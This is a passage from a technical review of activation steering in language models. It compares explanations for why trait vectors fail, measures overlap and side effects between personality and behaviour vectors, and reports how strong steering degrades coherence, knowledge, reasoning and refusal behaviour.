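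The two models agreed closely on therapist and agent traits but not on general ones, where Qwen3-8B had 16 steerable traits and gpt-oss-20b had seven. This only partly supports Tan and colleagues' conclusion that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. A model's training affects its default behavior and how much room that leaves for steering. But the two models also differ in size and family, so we can't attribute the difference to post-training alone.

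### Is the trait a straight line?

Researchers who add one vector to every input assume that a trait lies in the same direction everywhere in the model's activation space. If the structure is curved, the direction that strengthens the trait depends on the starting point. For example, if personas lay on a circle and a trait grew stronger anticlockwise, the trait would grow in the direction (0, 1) at the rightmost point, (−1, 0) at the top, and (0, −1) at the leftmost point. Adding (0, 1) everywhere would strengthen the trait at the rightmost point, have no immediate effect on it at the top, and weaken it at the leftmost point.

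In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) found evidence that personas lie on a curved surface. They gave about 2,000 persona descriptions to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, asked 40 questions under each persona, and averaged the model's activations for each one. The averages varied along roughly 15 to 23 dimensions, far fewer than the thousands of entries in an activation but more than the five traits of the Big Five. They then compared the straight-line distance between personas with the distance along the surface, measured through a chain of neighbouring personas.

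Each test of the two distances compared one persona with two others, one that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently. A distance was right if it placed the similar persona closer, so guessing would be right half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and distance along the surface 68.2%. A flat measure that gave more weight to unusual kinds of variation reached 64.3%, so curvature wasn't the only reason for the improvement.

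Xu and colleagues also steered models from one persona to another in steps, either in a straight line or along the curved surface. For the pairs of personas where the two paths differed most, the curved path raised a coherence score from 0.58 to 0.72 in the same model. It made little difference where the paths nearly coincided. The score measured how similar the model's replies were to one another, so repetitive replies would also score well. But three human annotators also rated the curved path more natural, giving it 3.82 out of 5 against 3.41 for the straight one.

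None of this directly explains why a trait vector fails on some inputs. The experiments moved between whole personas, such as a cautious doctor and a fictional villain, rather than strengthening a single trait. They also represented each persona by its average over 40 questions, which removes the differences between inputs that need explaining. The ceiling effects in earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite as a sign of curvature would also occur in a flat space, because the scale ends at 100.

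### Overlapping concepts

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on curvature. They keep the idea that each concept has a fixed, straight direction, but drop the assumption that the directions of independent concepts are at right angles. A space with d dimensions can contain at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another, and a model may represent many more concepts than that.

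For example, the directions for three concepts in a plane could be 120° apart. A step of length 1 along the first then moves the activation by −0.5 along each of the other two. The three directions also sum to zero, so one step along the first gives the same activation as two steps along the first plus one along each of the others. Someone who sees only the activation can't tell which combination produced it.

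Gao and colleagues argue that steering depends on this hidden combination. Each input has an ideal direction, which leads from its current activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A steering vector built from many inputs will miss that direction slightly. The miss helps if the target concept contributes more to it than the competing concepts do, and hurts if they contribute more, but an experimenter can't tell which is the case from the activations. Gao and colleagues conclude that the strength of the resulting sideways push is predictable but its effect on a single input is not. They report finding the structure they expected in tests with 100 concepts and several models. However, the hypothesis still assumes that steering works when the target concept outweighs the rest, which doesn't follow from overlap alone.

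### Weighing the explanations

Ceiling effects explain well why steering has little effect on traits the model already shows, such as patience, but they can't explain the reversals in multiple-choice tests, where steering lowers the score. That score is a difference between logits, which has no upper limit, and even a ceiling would only stop it from rising.

Disagreement among training pairs is the most directly supported explanation for why some datasets steer better than others. But the evidence is a correlation across 36 datasets in one model, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no comparable link between separation and steering success. To test whether disagreement makes steering worse, an experimenter could remove the pairs that disagree most with the average, rebuild the vector, and compare it on new inputs with a vector built after removing the same number of random pairs.

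Whether steering works on a given input depends partly on the vector. Braun found that vectors from different prompt types often succeeded on different inputs, even though they succeeded on much the same datasets. For some pairs of prompt types, one vector tended to work best on the inputs where the other worked worst. Curvature and overlapping concepts could both allow for this, because both make the outcome depend on the particular combination of vector and activation.

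If curvature is the main problem, a sycophancy vector built only from medical questions should backfire less often on new medical questions than one built from questions on every subject, because its examples start from nearby activations. If Gao and colleagues are right, the narrower vector should have less of an advantage, because similar questions can still involve different combinations of concepts.

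## Do vectors for different traits change different behaviour?

Researchers cannot tell whether two trait vectors change the same behaviour just from how much the vectors overlap. They can measure overlap from the vectors alone by computing cosines, but discriminant validity depends on whether steering towards one trait also changes others. To test that, they have to steer the model and score traits other than the target. Computing cosines is attractive because it is much faster than steering and scoring. If low cosines guaranteed separate effects, a developer could check hundreds of vectors in seconds.

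### How similar are the vectors?

Even for the Big Five, researchers disagree about whether vectors for different traits change different behaviour. Feng and colleagues describe their Big Five vectors as approximately orthogonal, and rely on this when they add and subtract vectors to build a personality. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports a similar result from comparing three sets of traits in three model families. It uses effective rank, which estimates how many separate directions a set of vectors covers, here as a share of the number of vectors. Vectors of equal length that are all at right angles score 100%. Vectors for the Big Five and for the MBTI, a popular test that sorts people into 16 types, scored 97% to 99%, while those for an ad hoc collection of traits scored only 85%.

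By contrast, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) reports substantial geometric dependence among the Big Five vectors extracted from LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B.

The two sides may differ more in their wording than in their measurements. Five vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.3 still have an effective rank of about 97% of the maximum, by the usual definition. A researcher could call these vectors nearly orthogonal based on their effective rank, or dependent based on their ten pairwise cosines, since 0.3 is far more than chance would produce in thousands of dimensions. Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that the traits are only "slightly coupled", a milder claim than substantial dependence.

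*The Assistant Axis* suggests that trait vectors may overlap moderately because they share a few main directions of variation. It extracted vectors for 240 traits and found that a few principal components, the directions along which the vectors differ most, covered much of the variation. The first component ran from traits that developers want in an assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, to traits they discourage, such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. The same analysis of vectors for several hundred characters, from consultants to ghosts, needed 4 to 19 components to explain 70% of the variance, depending on the model. Its first component also ran from assistant-like to fantastical characters, and was very similar in all three models tested.

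A list of 240 traits is bound to contain near-synonyms, such as "flippant" and "irreverent", so some of this overlap comes from the choice of traits. But vectors for traits that psychologists treat as distinct could also overlap because they share an assistant-like direction. Suppose the vectors for conscientiousness and agreeableness each have a cosine of 0.5 with that direction and nothing else in common. Their cosine with each other would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Five such vectors would have an effective rank of about 98%, even though each would push the model towards its default character.

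### What could explain the disagreement?

*Persona Trait Independence* found that independence depended mainly on the set of traits and much less on the model. Psychologists designed the Big Five to describe separate dimensions, whereas someone listing worrying chatbot behaviours has no reason to avoid overlap. The choice of traits can't explain the disagreement about the Big Five, because both sides used the same five traits.

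The extraction method is a more plausible explanation. Feng and colleagues extracted their vectors from the model's own responses under opposed system prompts. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* takes its steering method from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. That study used ready-made texts labelled high or low on each trait, with 5,000 of each. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text, took the difference between the high and low means at every candidate layer, and combined the layers into one direction per trait. Texts that show high agreeableness may also show high conscientiousness, and any such correlation would pass into the vectors.

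Their next step, projecting the five directions onto the main axes along which those directions varied, could also create overlap. The axes are at right angles, but the projected trait vectors need not be. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but projecting both onto the first axis turns each into (1, 0). The effect was probably small here, because the projection kept over 95% of the variation between traits. Their finding of a shared low-rank subspace still needs careful reading, because five vectors can never span more than five dimensions, however independent the traits are.

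There is less evidence about the choice of layer. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found that the relative strength of trait vectors in Llama-3.2-3B, measured by their length, changes with depth. The longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, but only 1.4 times at layer 14 and 1.6 times at layer 21, and the trait with the longest vector also changed. They also compared five conversational tones at layer 14. The cosines ranged from −0.45 for concise and expert to 0.46 for casual and empathetic, so some attributes overlap a good deal at a middle layer. These results don't show how the cosines between Big Five vectors change from layer to layer.

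*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that even a single trait has different vectors under different personas, so the setting in which vectors are extracted also matters. A direct test would be to extract vectors for the Big Five from one model with both methods and publish all ten pairwise cosine similarities at every layer. For now, the extraction method is the most likely explanation, but we infer this only by eliminating the alternatives.

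### Making the vectors orthogonal

If overlap causes side effects, removing it should help. The standard technique, called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, keeps one vector as it is and subtracts from the next whatever the two share. Take the unit vectors A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The part of B that lies along A is (0.6, 0), so

B − 0.6A = (0, 0.8)

Scaling this back to length one gives (0, 1), which is at right angles to A.

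Once the part it shares with A is removed, the new B vector has a cosine of only 0.8 with the original B. Steering along it moves the model only 0.8 times as far in the original direction, so the trait may become weaker. The order also matters, because the first vector keeps the shared part and the second loses it. If an agreeableness vector and an extraversion vector share warmth, whichever comes second loses that warmth, although it may belong to both traits.

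Bhandari and colleagues tested several ways of handling the overlap between trait vectors, from leaving the vectors unchanged to making them fully orthogonal. Steering one trait still changed the others even after they had removed all the linear overlap, and full orthogonalisation could weaken the steering.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that orthogonalising the vectors changed behaviour negligibly. This is less surprising for the Big Five and the MBTI, because removing the overlap between two vectors with a cosine of 0.1 leaves a vector that has a cosine of 0.995 with the original, so the steered model should behave almost as before. The result is more informative for the ad hoc set, where there was more overlap to remove. Ogasawara and colleagues, however, did recover some of the lost warmth by orthogonalising.

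### A matrix of side effects

The most thorough behavioural test is in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which measured how steering three open models towards each of 67 behaviours changed all the others. The behaviours cover seven areas of an assistant's work, from coding and tutoring to emotional support and safety. A few resemble personality traits, such as empathy and initiative. The exact figures may not carry over to the Big Five, because many of the behaviours, such as the tendency to make code more secure, are unlike personality traits.

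The vector for each behaviour was the difference in mean activations between prompts that express it and prompts that suppress it, scaled to length one and added at a middle layer. A vector entered the analysis only if it moved the score for its own behaviour in the intended direction. The models were then steered on 96 prompts of six kinds, including vague requests ("Book me a flight."), bugs to fix, angry complaints about an app and borderline questions about hacking.

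For each vector, they found the widest range of coefficients that left the text intact and tried five evenly spaced values across it. At each value the model wrote four responses to every prompt, which makes 20 responses per prompt. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt and each scored behaviour, Ong and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the 20 scores. Its slope is

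β = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Here s is the score of a response, α is the coefficient that produced it, ᾱ is the average coefficient, and the sums run over the 20 responses. The average slope over all prompts is M_ij, the effect of steering towards behaviour i on behaviour j. These averages fill a table called the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each vector and a column for each scored behaviour. Because the usable range of coefficients differs between vectors, Ong and colleagues multiply each slope by the width of the range, w_i, to get the total change in score:

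Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

In an invented example, the coefficients are −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, and the corresponding average empathy scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. The coefficients span 0.08, so the average score rises by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 points in total.

An entry counted as a side effect if it passed a significance test that allowed for the thousands of entries tested. The results were as follows:

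| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that changed their own behaviour | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of tested pairs with a side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a side effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Side effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

A typical vector therefore changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours, most of them slightly. In Gemma-3-4B, the initiative vector changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The largest side effect in that model was a 1.09-point increase in initiative from the vector for explaining policies clearly.

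The pattern is repeatable. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the rankings of the entries correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient, which suggests that the side effects come from the particular vectors rather than from disturbing the model in any direction. However, this control covered only six entries, so it was less thorough than the rest of the study.

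The judge is a bigger worry, because one model scored every behaviour. If its scores reflected a general good or bad impression of each response, as the schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates did in Campbell and Fiske's example, the vectors would appear to have many side effects. A second judge from another company ranked the responses it rescored in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. Agreement with a human rater was weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement reached the team's pass mark of 0.70 on only four behaviours, including empathy (0.99).

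### Elaborate and terse

Most of the variation in the matrix follows one pattern. About 64% of the variance in each model fits the formula

M_ij ≈ a_i × b_j

where a_i depends only on the vector and b_j only on the scored behaviour. Vectors with a high a made the model take more initiative, give more examples and guide the reader step by step. They also made it less punchy and less inclined to give minimal answers. Vectors with a negative a did the reverse. Ong and colleagues call this an axis from elaboration to terseness. Many vectors with quite different names were partly turning the same knob.

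The judge could evidently tell the 67 behaviours apart. When it scored ordinary, unsteered responses on them, the leading pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. A halo effect in the judge's scores would be a simpler explanation, but it doesn't fit this result.

Length is harder to separate from the axis. Ong and colleagues first modelled the side effects from length alone, by multiplying each vector's effect on length by each behaviour's sensitivity to length. This explained only 11% to 19% of the variance. They then used the unsteered responses to estimate how length affects each score, subtracted that effect from the steered responses' scores, and rebuilt the matrix. The main pattern grew stronger, so it doesn't come from a judge that simply rewards long answers. But vectors that lengthened the responses more also followed the pattern more strongly, with a correlation of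 0.93 or 0.94. Probably, these vectors make the model write more and the extra text contains the examples and explanations that the judge finds.

This is consistent with contrasting prompts leaving a component in many vectors that runs from terse to elaborate text. An experimenter could test this by subtracting the direction that the vectors share, steering with what remains and rebuilding the matrix. Ong and colleagues removed the shared direction when they compared cosines, but not when they steered.

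About half of the individual side effects came mostly from something other than the axis, and at least 80% kept their sign after the axis was removed. In the two Gemma models, side effects on refusal and other safety behaviours came mostly from other sources, so a developer who corrected for length would still have to check them separately.

### Why cosines miss the side effects

The side effects of steering often depend on which of two behaviours is steered. Cosine similarity cannot predict this difference, because the cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other significantly, 18% to 26% did so with opposite signs across the three models. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A stricter test confirmed all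 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 89 of the 90 it could check in Gemma-3-12B, which had 95 in total.

A small example shows how this can happen. A steering vector pushes the activation in some direction, but what the later layers do with the push determines which behaviour changes. Let r_B be the direction to which behaviour B responds, so that steering with v_A changes B by v_A · r_B. Suppose thoroughness and uncertainty have these directions:

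| | Steering vector v | Response direction r |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Uncertainty | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. The thoroughness vector also raises uncertainty by 1 ((1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1), and the uncertainty vector lowers thoroughness by 1 ((0, 1) · (1, −1) = −1). Both side effects are as large as the intended effects, although the two steering vectors are orthogonal. Orthogonalisation may achieve so little because it changes the angle between the steering vectors, while the side effects depend on the angle between one vector and the other behaviour's response direction.

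Ong and colleagues fitted a line that predicted side effects from cosines, leaving out one behaviour at a time and testing the line on it. Cosines explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%. Asymmetry can't be the only reason the predictions were weak, because in most pairs with effects in both directions, the two effects had the same sign, and a symmetric measure could have predicted those well.

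Their own forecast uses both kinds of direction from the example. They train a probe on unsteered text to find a direction r for each behaviour, and a linear map W that estimates how activations change between the steered layer and the layer where the probe reads them. The forecast side effect of steering with v_A on behaviour B is (Wv_A) · r_B. This ranked the side effects better than raw cosines did, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 against 0.14 to 0.28. Both are far below 0.79 to 0.91, the highest correlations possible given how repeatable the measurements are. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time.

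A popular safety check measures the cosine between a vector and the direction for refusal. In three analyses of Gemma-3-4B, this cosine correlated with the vector's real effect on refusal at only 0.01 to 0.24, so there is little support for treating a cosine near zero as reassuring. In the tenth of cases with the largest cosines, positive or negative, the cosine predicted the direction of the effect correctly 66% to 75% of the time, and a matched comparison couldn't separate its performance from that of the other method. A very high or very low cosine is therefore still a useful warning.

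### Steering towards two traits at once

Developers often want several traits together, such as a tutor who is both humorous and patient. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5, the strongest they used. For each trait they then compared the score with the highest score that its vector had achieved alone, and sorted the pairs into three groups:

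- In a constructive pair, both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points.
- In a dominant pair, one trait scores at least 50 and the other loses more than 20 points.
- In a destructive pair, both traits lose more than 20 points.

The outcome depended on whether the model already showed the traits without steering (natural traits) or only with it (steerable traits):

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
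|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Only 64 of 171 pairs worked as a developer would hope, and in a third of the pairs that combined two steerable traits, both traits were lost. Zeng and colleagues describe natural traits as anchors, because no pair that included one was destructive. This is to be expected, because a natural trait scores highly whether or not its vector works. A second vector therefore can't lower the score merely by interfering with the first, as it can for a steerable trait, which scores highly only because of its vector.

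The definitions of the groups overlap somewhat. If one trait falls from 90 to 60 and the other from 80 to 30, the pair counts as both dominant and destructive. Valid vectors should also produce some losses, because a response cannot easily be both somber and optimistic, or both angry and apathetic.

Other losses may come from steering too strongly. The sum of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is 1.4 times as long as either one, and longer still if the two overlap. Each vector was already at the maximum strength tested, so their sum might damage the text whatever the traits. Replacing one of the two with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from strength alone. The second vector also acts on activations that the first has already changed, while Zeng and colleagues extracted both from an unsteered model.

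The geometry measured by Ghasemi and colleagues offers two more explanations. First, if one vector is much longer than the other, it will dominate the sum, though scaling both to length one fixes this. Second, the angle between the vectors matters even after scaling. The concise and expert tones have a cosine of −0.45, so adding both unit vectors moves the activation by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each direction, about half of what the developer intended. Casual and empathetic have a cosine of 0.46, so the activation moves by 1.46. The right coefficient for one tone therefore depends on which others are present, and good coefficients get harder to find with every tone added.

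Ghasemi and colleagues combine traits by rotating the activation instead of adding vectors to it. They rotate it towards a combined target within the small subspace that contains all the chosen traits, which leaves its length and everything outside the subspace unchanged. They do this only for tokens whose activations point away from a chosen trait. They scored the method with a measure that is positive only if every trait improves, so a strong gain in one can't hide a loss in another. By this measure, it beat simple addition in three models with up to three traits at once, and the text stayed more coherent. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) instead extracts a separate direction for each combination and measures how much of it the single-trait directions explain. This avoids assuming that a combined personality is the sum of its parts, but requires a new extraction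 for each combination.

### Human traits correlate too

One defence of trait vectors is that personality traits are correlated in people too. Narcissistic people, for example, tend to be less honest and humble. A model trained on human writing has probably learned such correlations, so a narcissism vector that didn't change humility might represent narcissism poorly.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised each of 24 traits in three models, using prompting and training rather than steering, and measured the change in the other 23. On average, the other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 predict these changes from a summary of research on human personality. For fine-tuning, its predictions correlated with the results at 0.32 overall and at 0.41 for the pairs of traits most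 strongly related in people. The models' results correlated with one another at only about 0.69, so the predictions captured roughly half of what was predictable.

Training a model towards one trait also changes others, and these changes do not always match human psychology. Training a model to be cooperative, for example, lowered its agreeableness and made it more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology predicts. Human psychology also predicted the changes less well than a simple baseline, which assumed that training towards any trait would change each other trait by its average change under all the remaining targets. The baseline reached a correlation of 0.58. Much of the spillover was unrelated to the target trait, and in one model it mostly moved behaviour back towards that of the model before chat training.

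Hunter and colleagues also found that traits with opposite behaviour did not have opposite directions in activation space. In an earlier version of the experiment, they measured the direction in which fine-tuning towards each of 24 traits moved a model's activations. All 276 cosines between these directions were positive, including those between opposite traits. After they removed the direction common to all the training runs, the opposites still pointed no further apart than random pairs.

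When a steering vector for one trait also changes another, the second change is a fault if it is larger than the correlation between the traits in unsteered responses predicts. Suppose that, in unsteered responses, each extra 10 points of sycophancy go with 3 extra points of warmth. A vector that adds 40 points of sycophancy should then add about 12 points of warmth, and that increase is not a fault. If the vector adds 35 points of warmth, the other 23 need another explanation, such as the role-play in the extraction prompts.

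By this standard, many of the side effects that Ong and colleagues found are faults. If steering only reproduced correlations that already exist in the model's writing, the leading pattern in unsteered responses should resemble the elaboration axis, but the two correlated at just 0.05 to 0.27. The asymmetric pairs are harder to judge. A correlation between two traits is the same in both directions, but the effects of changing them need not be, even in people. For example, making someone anxious might keep them away from parties even if keeping them away from parties wouldn't make them anxious.

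Whether a vector's effect on a second trait is a problem also depends on what the vector is for. Someone writing a fictional flatterer will probably welcome the warmth that comes with a sycophancy vector. A developer who subtracts the same vector from a therapy chatbot can't accept the loss of warmth, even if the two traits go together in all people. The vector may represent sycophancy well and still be unsuitable for the chatbot.

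## What does strong steering do to the rest of the model's performance?

Strong steering makes a model's text less coherent and less relevant to the question. It can also affect the model's factual knowledge, its reasoning and which requests it refuses. Studies of personality vectors often check only coherence, as Subbiah and colleagues did when they chose their settings. A model could pass that check and still score lower on an exam, so each kind of performance needs its own test.

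### Why a large push does damage

A steering vector does most damage when it is long compared with the activations it changes. In models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the components of each layer rescale the residual stream to a standard size before they read it. Adding a long vector therefore shrinks everything else in the activation. Suppose the activation has length 20 and the added vector αv is at right angles to it. After rescaling, the original activation keeps this fraction of its usual size:

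20 / √(20² + ‖αv‖²)

The fraction is 0.97 if αv has length 5, 0.71 if it has length 20, and 0.20 if it has length 100. At length 100, the later layers receive little besides the trait vector, which is the same at every token. The model learned to process activations from ordinary text, which rarely look like this, so it may ignore the question or repeat itself.

What matters is therefore the strength of the push relative to the activation, |α|‖v‖ / ‖h‖, and the coefficient α is only one part of it. Imagine that one study scales its vector to length one and uses α = 200 where activations have length 1,000, while another leaves its vector at length 25 and uses α = 2 where activations have length 100. The relative strengths are

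(200 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.2 and (2 × 25) / 100 = 0.5

The second coefficient is a hundred times smaller than the first, but the push is two and a half times stronger. Even equal relative strengths may have different effects at different layers. Token positions matter too. Tan and colleagues steered only the last token of the prompt, whereas personality studies usually steer every token of a long answer. A paper should therefore report the layer, the token positions, and the lengths of the vector and the activations. Coefficient scales also differ widely between methods. On the smaller of their two models, Yang and colleagues used 5 as the strongest coefficient for the difference of means and the weakest for a method called ODESteer.

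Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how far steered activations are from those the model produces when a prompt asks for the trait. They had Llama-3.2-3B write responses under an instruction to be sycophantic, then ran the same responses through the model with and without the instruction. The difference at each token is the shift that the instruction causes. They compared it with the shift that steering causes:

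relative error = ‖prompt shift − steering shift‖ / ‖prompt shift‖

An unsteered model has an error of 1. Methods that steered a single layer had errors above 1 at that layer, meaning the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. This can happen even when the vector contains the right shift. For example, if the prompt shifts an activation by (1, 0) and steering shifts it by (1, 2), the error is 2. The error fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the model partly recovers from an unusual shift.

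### Trait scores rise and then fall

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (which has also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), tested steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours included Big Five traits, harmful tendencies such as sycophancy, character types such as pirates, formatting habits, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each one, they computed a steering vector as a difference of means from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance.

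Trait scores rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. Trait scores probably fell because the responses became incoherent, which left the judge little evidence of traits such as sycophancy. Scores for a few behaviours, mostly to do with formatting, kept rising with stronger steering, which makes sense because an incoherent response can still be double-spaced. Feng and colleagues found that most trait scores rose up to their largest coefficient, 2, but they may not have tested coefficients large enough to reach the peak.

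Bas and Novak also compared steering with a prompt that told the same model which persona to adopt:

| Behaviours | Trait score with steering | Trait score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The researchers conclude that steering can adjust dispositions the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life. Steered responses were also much lower in quality than prompted ones. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

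Bas and Novak don't state which coefficients produced the personality score of 90.8, and the 49.3 is an average over all trials and all five kinds of behaviour. The figures therefore don't show that a score of 90.8 comes with a loss of nearly half the model's coherence. The two analyses are also hard to reconcile, because personality traits peaked lower than character types in the sweep but scored 23.7 points higher in the comparison with prompting.

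If the coherence average covers the whole range of coefficients, it includes settings that no developer would choose. For example, the average would be 50 if half the responses scored 90 and half scored 10, and a developer could then avoid most of the damage by choosing the coefficient carefully. If the average comes only from the coefficients behind the trait scores, the judge gave high personality scores to text that was often barely coherent. Telling these cases apart would require the trait and coherence scores at each coefficient, for personality traits alone.

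Bas and Novak report that the separation between positive and negative examples doesn't predict success, based on a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours. They describe separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores. They take the result to mean that simple statistics about a vector can't help in choosing its coefficient.

The rise and fall of trait scores offers another explanation. If the vectors kept their original lengths and all received the same coefficients, short vectors would steer too weakly and long ones too strongly, and only those in between would reach the peak. A correlation measures a steady rise or fall, so it could be near zero even if length mattered a great deal. Plotting trait scores against relative strength would test this.

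In the plotted results for a vegan persona, vectors extracted from more examples allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed. This may be because random error in the vector, which shrinks as the number of examples grows, adds to the change in the model's activations without strengthening the trait. Some of the damage from strong steering may therefore come from extracting the vector from too few examples.

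### Fluency, relevance, knowledge, reasoning and safety

A coherence score combines several abilities that can fail separately. A fluent answer may ignore the question, and a relevant answer may contain a factual or arithmetic error. Even if steering leaves these abilities intact, the model may still comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

Yang and colleagues measured these effects separately with a set of tests called SteerScope. They steered two of Google's small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, towards 500 concepts that were not personality traits. The eleven measures of side effects included relevance, fluency, performance on exam questions in many subjects (the MMLU benchmark) and on easy mathematics problems, truthfulness, social bias, and how often the models complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

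Their published tables give losses in relevance and fluency on the judge's scale from 0 to 2. The results below are for English questions and use the coefficient that gave each method its best combined score for concept, relevance and fluency. Each cell lists Gemma-2-2B first and Gemma-2-9B second. The last two rows are learned methods from Heyman and Vandeputte that adjust the steering at each token.

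| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.08 | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.14 |
| Token-dependent, one layer | 0.78 / 1.22 | 0.59 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.14 |
| Token-dependent, all layers | 1.31 / 1.41 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.10 |

Steering with the difference of means lowered relevance by more than 0.8 points for every point it added to the concept score, in both models. Prompting lowered relevance by about 0.12 points per point gained in the smaller model and 0.04 in the larger one. In Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, steering with the difference of means reduced the smaller model's fluency by an average of 0.58, more than twice the loss in English, although the concept score rose by almost the same amount.

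Personality steering may reduce relevance less than this. Many concepts have nothing to do with the question, so a response can express them only by changing the subject, whereas a model can be warm or anxious while answering almost anything. Unrelated concepts don't explain the gap between the methods, though, because prompting with the same concepts reduced relevance only a little.

Weak steering sometimes improved Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction as well as the strength of steering. MMLU is a lenient test of steering because scoring uses the logits for the available options, so the model never has to write a sentence. A model could do well on it and still become incoherent in a long reply. The mathematics test allows up to 1,024 tokens of working,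 so an early mistake can make the final answer wrong.

Safety includes both resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Fewer successful attacks may only mean that the model's text got worse, since a model that produces nonsense can't give usable instructions for causing harm. In Gemma-2-9B, the steering methods ranked fairly similarly on most side effects, but refusal of harmless requests had weak or negative correlations with most of the others. Choosing the method that best preserves fluency or knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee sensible refusals.

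Yang and colleagues divided the loss on each of the eleven measures by that measure's range and averaged the results. In both models, no steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt without a larger average loss. This result didn't depend much on weighting the measures equally. They also drew a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of the draws no competing method beat the prompt on both concept score and side effects. That figure fell to 89% and 92% in the two models when a few measures carried most of the weight, so a developer who cares about only one or two abilities might reach a different conclusion.

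A coherence check can also miss much of the damage. In Gemma-2-9B, the all-layer method had an average loss of 0.12 across eleven measures, or about 1.32 in total. The losses in relevance and fluency, divided by their two-point range, were only 0.10 and 0.05, so the other nine measures must have lost about 0.13 each on average. This estimate is rough because the relevance and fluency figures come from a smaller set of concepts, but most of the damage was evidently to abilities that neither score measures.

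### Trait vectors held at a fixed strength

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that their personality vector method preserves general abilities. They tested three models on MMLU with and without their system. With it, accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.70 in one model, rose from 0.66 to 0.67 in another, and stayed at 0.64 in the third.

But the system sets its own coefficients. Before each answer, the model predicts from the question how much each trait should change, from −2 to 2, and the system applies only coefficients larger than 0.5 in magnitude. On MMLU the predictions were close to zero, so the models probably answered most questions without steering. The test shows that the system can detect when personality is irrelevant, which is useful in a product, but it gives little evidence of whether a model can answer exam questions while a trait vector is acting on it.

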